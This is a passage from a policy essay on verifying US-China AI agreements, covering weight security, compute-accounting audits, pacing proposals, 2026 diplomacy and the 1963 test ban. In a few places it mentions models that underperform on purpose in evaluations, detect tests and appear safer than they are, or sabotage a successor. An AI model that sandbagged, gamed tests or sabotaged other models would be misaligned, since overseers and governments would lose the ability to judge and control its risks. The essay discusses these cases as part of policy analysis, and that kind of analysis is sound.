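That was in November 2024, and later events make it less convincing. In September 2026 American agencies warned that six AI firms based in China had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation uses a model's outputs, so others can copy its capabilities without obtaining its weights. The techniques behind AI progress can also leak. In a follow-up report, RAND describes them as far harder to contain than weights because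 they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

Acting alone is also harder at level 5 than at level 3. If isolation slowed American developers while Chinese ones carried on as before, the US government might decide that the protection wasn't worth the delay. An agreement to accept the same delay could help, but each side would want to check the other's compliance, and both would again face the problem of showing their defences to a rival.

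Still, most of the benefit of better security goes to the country that pays for it, even if no other country does the same. This is a good reason to start with domestic security and save negotiating time for rules that need a rival's cooperation. But national checks would compete with other inspections for security specialists.

### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND points out that guarding particular copies then has no value. Inspectors could find perfect security at the developer's data centre while thousands of people ran the same model at home.

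This makes a treaty on weight security more contentious than it sounds. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that China has embraced open-weight models, which researchers say is closing the gap with the United States. A clause requiring level 4 protection for every covered model would in effect ban developers from publishing those models. Leading American companies that keep their weights secret could comply by spending more on security, but a Chinese company that publishes its best models would have to change its business.

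Negotiators could limit the clause to models above some level of danger. Each model would then need a capability evaluation before release, and it is difficult to choose a threshold and to detect models that underperform on purpose. Developers also cannot withdraw a published model if later tests show it is more dangerous than they thought, whereas they can shut off access to one kept on their own servers.

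### Watching every copy from a few sites

Weight security makes several other rules easier to check. Scher and Thiergart note that many rules, including a requirement to follow a safety case, depend on monitoring every running copy of a model. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. Inspectors could then confirm that the weights match the ones they tested and that the agreed filters are running. They could also check that the model uses no more computation per task than it did in the test.

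Limits on outgoing data would also help with compute caps, because they restrict the bandwidth that distributed training needs. A government that installed them only to stop spies might later find it easier to show that it is complying with a cap.

Level 5 could also make inspection harder. A network with no outside connection can't send monitoring data to a foreign inspectorate, and adding a channel would mean changing part of a finished security design. Developers who want to be ready by 2028 or 2029 have to plan their buildings and chips now. Governments that may later want an agreement could ask them to leave room for monitoring equipment, which would probably cost far less than rebuilding the sites.

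## Why checking procedures may require counting compute first

Inspectors might confirm that a developer ran every required test on its declared model, yet miss a second, untested model trained on chips they never saw. Hidden chips could also let a developer exceed a compute cap undetected. Verifying either procedures or limits may therefore require compute accounting, so effort spent on it would serve both.

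### The argument from hidden hardware

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that nearly every proposal for pacing AI (deliberately delaying more capable models) needs compute accounting, even if the rule never mentions computing power. The argument has four steps:

1. A rule that requires safeguards needs some restriction on developers who lack them, such as a halt to large training runs.
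2. A developer can ignore the halt, or leave out the safeguards, on hardware that nobody monitors.
3. Auditors therefore have to check what the known chips are doing and also show that no important work is happening elsewhere.
4. Doing both amounts to compute accounting.

The first step can be challenged, because a government could fine the developer or keep its product off the market without anyone counting chips. But a developer that can't sell a model can still use it for AI research, which is mainly what pacing proposals are meant to slow.

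Suppose a company is not allowed to use a model for its own research until the model is nine months old. Auditors have to confirm that no internal job runs a newer one. They also have to distinguish internal jobs from customers' jobs, because an outside firm could do research with the new model and pass the results back. The company might also use a competitor's newer model instead. Any of this could happen on chips that the auditors don't know about.

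Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that approving a good safety case for one model is not enough, because the parties also have to show that nobody is developing AI outside the approved cases.

The claim that compute must be counted first is weaker for procedures than for limits. Lifland says that checking safeguards "often" requires compute accounting, and he has medium confidence in his overall argument. Dean and Larsen consider accounting clearly necessary for limits on computing power but only "highly desirable" for other restrictions and safeguards.

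### How an allocation audit would work

Dean and Larsen propose an audit in four steps. First, the company logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the time and the chip-hours used. The log also records details that depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Further details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Who owns the job, its code and datasets, and any AI agents or further jobs it started |
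| Serving customers | The account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the company later trains on it |
| Internal use of models | The same, plus any research jobs the model launched |
| Safety monitoring | The owner, the model, the amount of text, and which job it monitors |

The company also keeps transcripts of what models read and wrote, except where it has promised a customer not to retain them. That exception could let a friendly firm with such a contract do AI research that leaves no transcripts for auditors to read.

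In the second step, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. It then uses AI systems and human reviewers to classify each job by whether it makes models more capable. Capability work includes running experiments on algorithms, preparing training data and training stronger models. The company also estimates how much of its hardware is idle, for example because a rack is new or a chip is a spare.

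Third, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability work takes 66% of computing power before any slowdown, including customer work that the company trains on. After the company shifts its resources, capability work falls to 20% and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Each report would explain the method, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company classed as non-capability work. Projects that use more computing power would be more likely to be chosen.

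Fourth, an outside auditor checks the report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it somewhere that false statements are penalized, eventually in their financial disclosures. Executives might still lie, or employees might deceive them, but a chief executive who is liable for the figures has a strong reason to check them internally first.

### What a 6% error would allow

Dean and Larsen judge the basic version of this audit too weak to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a much stronger reason to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could hold the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure. That estimate depends on companies accepting a more intrusive audit than the four steps alone, and presumably on the seven listed kinds of attack including the most serious ones. Dean and Larsen published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident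 in any given detail.

Whether 6% is good enough depends on the rule. If the 6% is a share of all the company's computing power, a company under the 15% cap that Dean and Larsen propose could use up to 21% for capability work. That is 40% more than the rule allows but less than a third of the 66% in their example, so the cap would keep most of its effect.

The same error could defeat a safety procedure. A company with 100,000 H100s has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the audit missed 6% of those, the company would have about 2 million unaudited chip-hours, enough for at least two training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP even if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. Retraining a copy of a model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests would take far less compute. So an audit that works well for a cap on shares can't guarantee that every copy of a model has had its safety training.

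Part of this error may come from classification, since a company can break the cap without hiding any chips by labeling capability research as something else. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slower company, 11% of computing power goes to research that supposedly does not improve capabilities. If half of that research does improve them, the true capability share is 25.5% instead of the reported 20%.

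Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that experts would apply in much the same way and that still works when companies relabel projects to get around it. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet both conditions, but it would leave no room for safety research or for serving customers. So they exclude some categories and count doubtful cases as capability work, because they think a false alarm does less harm than a miss. They also ignore activities that need little computing power. That is reasonable for a cap on compute, but it would miss an idea that takes little compute to develop and makes every later training run more efficient.

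The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests avoiding some of these judgements by requiring each company to devote a minimum share of its computing power to safety research and publish the results, along with most of the code. A company could still label capability research as safety research, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mainly check that the work had been published. However, companies might keep their best models and algorithms out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful.

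### A limit needs a rule for relaxing it

Limits depend on procedures too, because unless a compute cap is permanent, someone has to decide when developers may exceed it. Governments would need evidence from tests, safety cases or some other risk assessment that a more capable model is safe enough. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats the ability to restrain AI development and the ability to evaluate its risks as separate requirements for developing advanced AI safely. A government with only the first could stop developers but would not know when to let them continue.

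A weak test can waste much of what a limit achieved. Suppose half of the models that developers submit for release from a cap are safe, and the test passes 90% of the safe models and 30% of the dangerous ones. (These figures are invented.) The chance that a model which passes is dangerous is

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

If better methods cut the pass rate for dangerous models to 10%, the chance falls to 0.10. Developers also have a stronger reason to prepare a model for the test when passing it lifts a limit, so the original 30% may be too low.

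A cap can let governments postpone finding out which safety procedures work, but they still have to find out. If they start validation studies only after the cap takes effect, developers may have to wait years for a usable release rule, and pressure to lift the cap without one will presumably grow.

Waiting also has a drawback if algorithms keep improving. Developers accumulate better methods while they can't start a large run, then use them all at once, which Lifland calls a "software overhang". If efficiency triples each year, a training run that starts six months late achieves about 1.7 times (3^0.5) as much with the same computation. Limiting the computing power available for research would shrink the overhang, which is one reason Lifland prefers an allocation cap to a rule that only delays training runs.

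### Three proposals from 2026

Three proposals from the second half of 2026 put these pieces in different orders. The AI Futures Project lists four options for the United States, to be introduced roughly from simplest to most demanding.

The first is a temporary halt to improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Auditors would not need to separate safety research from capability research, because neither would be allowed. Companies could still generate training data in advance.

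The second option sets minimum shares, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. The third restricts AI research to models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The project recommends choosing only one of these two. Lifland and Dean later judged compute caps about as good as such delays or slightly better, and thought combining the two would be best if politically possible. A cap slows research immediately, while a delay has larger effects later.

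Under the fourth option, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set a maximum. The project prefers this in principle because it rewards companies for taking precautions as well as for going slowly. A company that caught a model sabotaging its successor, for instance, would have a reason to withdraw that model. But the assessments are subjective, companies would press for favourable ones, and a government could use them against a company it disliked.

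The project's illustrative ceiling is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. If three companies operated at that ceiling, the combined chance would reach 40% after about 17 months (1 − 0.99⁵¹). The project calls this level of risk enormously high. A risk threshold can therefore be fully verifiable and still permit a great deal of harm.

The Institute for Progress proposes "if-then" pacing rather than an immediate slowdown. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous. If companies crossed a threshold, incentives would lead them to shift staff and computing power towards safety or wider use of existing models. Meanwhile, the government would gather information and develop verification technology, including a data centre whose work outsiders could fully check.

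This avoids an unnecessary slowdown, but it depends heavily on measuring the right thing in time. The institute notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested faster progress with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If a threshold had depended on the speed of progress, the choice of benchmark might have determined whether companies had crossed it.

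Amodei's November 2026 plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, combines mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories. The government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, shows how auditors could check a similar wait. A developer would file a hash of each new version's weights with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The filing date shows when the wait began, but an auditor who wants to know whether the developer is also using a version it never filed has to look at what the company's chips are running.

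| Proposal | What it requires from the start | What it restricts | What decides when the restriction applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Auditors with extensive access | All frontier development, then shares of computing power or the models used for research, then risk | Measured capabilities, later estimated risk |
| Institute for Progress | More information, public testing capacity and verification research | The most dangerous automated research | Thresholds that the government has yet to set |
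| Amodei | Risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside laboratories | Risky training and early use of much stronger models | Assessments and the jump in capability |

All three proposals combine procedures with limits. Leicht would too, partly because limits on inputs alone seem fairly easy to game. The three proposals differ mainly in what a government should do while its measurements are still poor. The AI Futures Project would use a blunt limit, the Institute for Progress would prepare, and Amodei would rely more on people who can watch the developers directly.

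### Inside one country and between two

Counting compute before checking procedures is fairly practical within one country. The government can demand records, protect whistleblowers and punish executives, and it usually has no interest in helping a company hide chips. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors inside companies, backed by government enforcement, should be enough for domestic rules. It suggests that if penalties are harsh enough, whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough without auditors.

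The argument from hidden hardware is stronger between the United States and China, because a government can build a secret data centre and order its staff to keep quiet. But Harack and colleagues estimate that it could take five years to build a system of compute accounting that a rival would trust and that protects each side's secrets. If inspectors had to complete that system before checking any procedure, several generations of models would appear in the meantime.

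Shutting down hardware could serve as a substitute. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would then let the data centres reopen. The AI Futures Project says that two unprepared countries might each have to switch off most of their AI chips for a time. Confirming that a building draws almost no power is much easier than classifying thousands of jobs inside it, but a shutdown is extremely expensive because customers lose the models too.

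A less drastic arrangement would let chips run approved models but not train new ones. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that the scenario *AI 2040* puts this arrangement first and verified training second. Lui warns against staking most technical and political effort on inference-only verification. Checking training is probably harder, but it would let some training continue. Under a ban on all training, inspectors would have no new safety training to check, and developers couldn't retrain a model to fix a fault that users discover. Safety procedures would then consist mostly of filters, monitoring and tests of existing models.

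The same percentage limit can also allow two countries very different amounts of capability research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. If both countries limited capability research to 15% of their computing power, the American share would equal about 1.35 times China's entire supply (0.15 × 9). China would have little reason to accept this as equal restraint. It might ask for a common ceiling in chip-hours, which would require each country to reveal its total. Companies can disclose percentages without revealing their totals, so an audit designed for American companies would need changes before two governments could base a treaty on it.

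### Spot checks before the accounting exists

Some procedures can be checked without compute accounting. If a rule requires a public chatbot to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, inspectors can test the chatbot that customers use. A secret model elsewhere may be dangerous, but it doesn't change what those customers can get. Rules on reporting accidents or protecting whistleblowers don't require compute accounting either. Lifland's argument is about how companies develop and use AI internally, and it is much weaker for harm that comes through a public product.

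For internal procedures, the value of a spot check depends on how much a developer would save by cheating. Suppose a required test costs $2 million in staff time and delay, while training the model secretly on scattered, less efficient hardware would cost an extra $20 million. Hiding the model to avoid the test makes no sense. A developer might still skip the test and hope that nobody notices, which is exactly what a spot check can catch. If the rule instead forbids a model worth $1 billion, the extra $20 million is a minor expense. (All three figures are invented.)

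So procedures that barely hold developers back need less complete accounting of compute than strict limits do. The more a safeguard holds developers back, the closer it comes to needing the same accounting as a limit. Dean and Larsen give the example of avoiding "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers instead of text that people can read. If neuralese made models much more capable, developers would have reason to evade a ban on it by using hidden chips.

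Spot checks can also expose gaps in the accounting. An inspector reading a training record might find data generated by an undeclared model, or a starting checkpoint with no recorded origin. Either would be a reason to look for missing chips. But finding no violations at declared sites is weak evidence about the rest of a country, as the IAEA discovered in Iraq.

The same visit can serve both to count compute and to check safety procedures. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how it allocates its computing power and says it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations. They would have access comparable to its internal risk teams' and would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how compute is divided. They could begin with procedures that burden the company too little to be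 worth evading, and take on more demanding ones as the accounting covers more of its chips.

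## Whether agreeing on procedures makes limits harder or easier to reach

The fourth premise is that governments that pursue safety procedures become less likely to agree on capability limits. No rival governments have agreed on such limits for AI, so there is only indirect evidence, from this year's diplomacy, experiments on public opinion and the history of nuclear testing.

### What governments agreed on in 2026

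During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and President Donald Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that, as of mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

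The dialogue may lead to work on procedures. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Exchanging practices would not commit either side to following them, and the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The agreement goes further than one from November 2024, in which Xi and President Joe Biden said that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump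 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the new understanding will work.

The White House Accord of 29 September is domestic and voluntary. Reuters (December 2026), in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", reports that the six companies in it will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls that the auditors will audit against are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

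| Measure | Kind | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| US-China AI dialogue | Exchange of views, perhaps leading to procedures | Any agreed step for developers |
| Incident channel | Notification | A definition of an incident, and a response to an alert |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Procedure | An explanation of how it works, and any way to check it |
| White House Accord | Procedure | Standards for the auditors, and legal force |

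None of these is a capability limit, because a developer could build a model of any capability without breaking them. The military understanding comes closest, but it restricts how armed forces use AI, not how capable the AI may become.

The diplomatic effort behind these measures looks modest. The September summit also dealt with tariffs, coal, rare earths, fentanyl and Iran. Still, its agenda may have had room for only one or two items on AI. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the US government to raise pacing at the September talks, arguing that key groups might ignore the idea until Washington or Beijing treated it as at least a possibility. The announced results do not mention pacing.

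### Compliance with an undemanding agreement

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) measure the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. They argue that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little change. A deeper agreement gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement. Compliance with a shallow agreement is weak evidence that a deep one would work.

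The White House Accord could turn out to be shallow. Several of the companies had already published safety policies, so they might have formed safety teams and hired auditors without it. The rise in compliance, Δp, would then be close to zero. Officials could still cite compliance by all six companies and conclude that stricter rules are unnecessary.

Companies may welcome that conclusion. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled firms that voluntarily cut pollution just enough to discourage consumers from lobbying for stricter rules. In their model, the public can still benefit because it gets some reduction without paying for lobbying. For AI, that would depend on whether the voluntary steps reduce harm, which nobody has shown.

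Downs and colleagues explain why a record of compliance can mislead, but they don't say whether a shallow agreement displaced a deeper one. The shallow agreement may have been the best one available.

### Whether a mild measure weakens support for a strong one

*Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments that tested this kind of displacement, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Participants considered whether to introduce a carbon tax, and some also saw a milder option, a "nudge" that would enrol households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out. Support for the tax was lower among those who saw the nudge, even though a government could adopt both.

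The researchers suggest that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. They could remove the effect by telling participants how little the nudge would achieve and by making the tax seem less costly. People then supported the tax as much as before and did not turn against the nudge.

Related studies have had mixed results. *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived* (Werfel, 2017) found that people in Japan who had just listed their own energy-saving actions became less willing to support a carbon tax. The effect depended on people believing that enough progress had been made. *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) found that a focus on personal sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. These studies are not strict replications of the nudge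 experiments, because their designs differ, but together they suggest that mild measures weaken support mainly when people believe those measures are enough.

A deal on AI procedures could easily create that belief. It sounds reassuring, requires no sacrifice from voters and leaves existing products on the market. Telling the public how little the deal achieves might help, but governments have little reason to do so. Bessent called the military understanding one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

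So far, Americans do not seem to regard the problem as solved. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll published in early October, shortly after the summit and the Accord. In the poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Without a comparable earlier figure, the poll can't show whether the two deals reduced concern. The question was also about AI in general, and people who think it is moving too fast may disagree about what to do.

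### The test ban of 1963

In 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor, but they might also use the visit to spy.

By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. A compromise on the number might not have been enough, since, as Daley notes, the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work and about the wording of the treaty.

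Khrushchev then withdrew the offer. In July he proposed a ban that left out underground tests and so needed no inspectors. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in less than two weeks, and the US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

To win the military's support for the treaty, President John F. Kennedy's administration promised to keep up a vigorous programme of underground testing. About two-thirds of all American and Soviet nuclear tests took place after the treaty, all of them underground. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Countries did not sign a comprehensive ban until 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first.

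The partial treaty probably relieved the pressure for a full ban. Much of the public campaign had been about radioactive fallout, which parents feared was getting into their children's milk. Once testing moved underground, most of the fallout stopped. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, describes how American concern about nuclear weapons faded after 1963, and counts the treaty among the causes. The Vietnam War also drew activists away.

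It is much less clear that a full ban would have come soon without the partial one. Khrushchev had already withdrawn his offer to allow inspections when he proposed the partial treaty, so it did not replace an offer that was still open. Kennedy would also have needed two-thirds of the Senate to accept a ban that military leaders opposed. The partial treaty may have made a full ban in the late 1960s less likely, but it reduced fallout immediately.

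The 1963 treaty is an awkward precedent for people who prefer limits on AI. It was itself a limit, not a procedure, and governments chose it because they could check it from a distance. A compute cap could displace stronger limits in the same way. Governments might cap large training runs, which they can monitor by counting chips, and postpone limits on AI research for another thirty years. If a government wins support for the cap with a promise like the one made to the military, in this case to fund research into better algorithms, it will speed up the progress that weakens the cap.

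Modest cooperation can also make stronger rules easier to reach. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to cooperate on research into the ozone layer but did not limit any of the chemicals that damage it. Two years later, many of the same governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main ones, and later to phase them out. The convention had given them a legal framework and a group of officials and scientists who already knew one another, although the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica, published in 1985, also added urgency. In nuclear testing, a Group of Scientific Experts from several countries spent two decades developing and trying out monitoring methods that Daley says were used in the 1996 test-ban treaty. Daley thinks that pace would be too slow for AI, and recommends short cycles of joint testing that could start before any agreement.

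### How much displacement it would take

Suppose a government can agree on safety procedures now, and might agree on a compute cap later. In the worked example used earlier, verified procedures provide 0.06 of assurance and a verified cap provides 0.15. If the procedures reduce the chance of ever reaching a cap by d, they do more harm than good only if

d × 0.15 > 0.06

so d has to be more than 0.4, or 40 percentage points. If the chance of a cap was 60% and the deal cuts it to 10%, the government ends up with 0.075 in expected assurance (0.06 + 0.1 × 0.15) instead of 0.09. If the chance was only 30%, even losing it completely leaves the government better off, with 0.06 instead of 0.045.

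These figures assume that the procedures provide reasonable assurance. If they provide only 0.01, they do net harm once they reduce the chance of a cap by 7 percentage points. Moderately useful procedures can reduce that chance much more before they do net harm, so the fourth premise depends heavily on the second. Both results also depend on how likely a cap was in the first place.

### Whether a limit is on offer

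Neither the American nor the Chinese government is currently offering to limit AI capabilities. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September call for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Trump had shown no interest either, and Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Stan, the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

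If governments can't negotiate a limit this year, diplomats lose almost nothing by spending the year on procedures. Their work on procedures also doesn't delay the verification equipment that a later limit would need, because engineers would build it.

But the deals governments will accept can change, partly in response to what other governments ask for. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It recommends that the United States prepare to restrict trade with China to bring about a mutual slowdown, so it treats a limit as achievable if the United States is willing to restrict trade.

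A threat to trade could do serious damage, and would probably put the AI dialogue at risk too. In September the two governments extended their trade truce by only two months. China can also retaliate, as it did the previous year when it restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs. The argument about second place also helps explain why procedures are easier to negotiate than a cap, which can freeze the gap between the leader and the follower. A required test applies equally to both.

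Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they consider mutual restraint the rational choice for each country. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a simple model of how that could be true. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If your rival is going to rush, you would rather build it first. If your rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you may prefer to hold back too.

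Suppose a government values a world it leads at 1, a world shared with its rival at s, and extinction at 0. It puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it rushes and 10% if nobody does. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and restraint is worth 0.9 × s, so restraint is better if s is above about 0.56. A government that puts those risks at 2% and 1% prefers restraint only if s is above about 0.99 (0.98/0.99), which means it would have to regard sharing power as almost as good as leading.

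Whether either government will offer a limit depends largely on how dangerous it thinks AI is and what it expects the other to do. Work on procedures can affect both. If Chinese and American testers compare methods and then find dangerous behaviour in their own models, their governments may take the risk more seriously. Leicht and Singer similarly suggest that China's position may well change as its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own systems. Keeping a small promise also gives a rival some reason to expect that a government will keep a larger one, though the argument of Downs and colleagues suggests that keeping a very easy promise gives very little.

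Exchanging test results could make limits harder to reach if models detect the tests and look safer than they are. Two governments that share such results might reassure each other and see less need for a limit.

### Whether governments should want limits

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that the United States should not accept any binding international constraints on AI. They say countries cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and authoritarian states would use American restraint to catch up. Checking compliance would require access to models, data and code that no government is likely to grant. Even people within one country disagree about what counts as "safe" or "aligned". McBride and Thierer still consider dialogue wise, so they would presumably have little objection to an incident channel.

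Some of this applies more to procedures than to limits. Governments that can't agree on what an aligned model is will struggle to write a rule requiring alignment training, but they can count chips without settling the question. McBride and Thierer also cite AI companies' early refusal to let safety institutes test unreleased models, and China's refusal to sign a nonbinding document on military AI. Britain's AI Security Institute has since tested several unreleased models, although it belongs to a friendly country. The understanding of November 2026 weakens the China example a little, but it is also nonbinding and nobody can yet check it.

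Their strongest argument is about the American lead. A country that expects to stay ahead and sees little danger in its own models has no reason to accept a cap. The government in the example above that puts the risk at 2% is in this position. The argument is weaker if the country's own models are very dangerous, because being first would then not protect it.

Carlsmith takes the danger seriously and supports building the ability to restrain AI development, but also lists ways that restraint could do harm. It could concentrate power, especially if governments merge AI development into one project or if one country uses military superiority to enforce the rules. Democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. A badly designed limit could cause a backlash without making anyone safer, and an early push for limits might then displace later, better ones.

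Delay also does harm if safe superintelligence would prevent many deaths. Carlsmith puts the current risk of death at about 0.75% per person per year, and the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at perhaps 0.1% per year. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith expects the first few years of a pause to exceed that threshold easily, but is less sure about decades. This supports a limit that can be lifted more than a permanent ban.

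An international process for relaxing a limit on AI capabilities would be hard to design. Within one country, a neutral regulator can read a company's safety case and keep its secrets. Between rival countries, Carlsmith points out, some reviewers might work for the other side, and any methods they passed on could speed up a secret project. The leading country would have the most to lose. Negotiators seeking an agreement on procedures face the same problem whenever inspectors need to see how a model was trained. If they solve it, they will have done part of the work of designing a limit that governments can safely relax.

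### When displacement is likely

An agreement on procedures is most likely to displace one on limits if the two compete for a single place on the agenda. Leaders' summits come closest to this, because a president may be willing to discuss only one AI agreement alongside tariffs and rare earths, and whichever one officials put forward will take that place. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Florida, which both leaders plan to attend. A standing dialogue reduces the problem because officials can take up several subjects over time, provided that both governments let them discuss limits.

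If the same few officials handle everything, they could become a bottleneck even if each government has plenty of engineers and diplomats. Bessent leads on both trade and AI for the United States, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the September AI talks within consultations on economic and trade issues. A separate technical group could work on verifying limits while Bessent and his counterparts negotiate a procedure.

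The remaining danger is that the public, or the government, mistakes the first agreement for a solution. This is more likely if the agreement removes the harm people notice most, as the 1963 treaty did with fallout. A deal that stopped AI-assisted fraud, for instance, might reduce public concern about AI much more than it reduced the risk of a catastrophe. An incident channel could have the opposite effect, because each alert would remind both governments that the problem remained. But if the alerts stayed secret, they would not affect public opinion.

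An agreement on procedures can still displace limits even if its text names limits as the larger goal. The preamble of the 1963 treaty committed its parties to seek an end to all nuclear tests, and they went on testing for decades. A fixed date for talks on limits would be harder to ignore, as would a clause that triggers those talks when AI tests find a specified ability, similar to "if-then" pacing. Negotiators should also be careful what they promise opponents of the first deal, because ruling out a compute cap to win support for safety procedures would itself displace limits.
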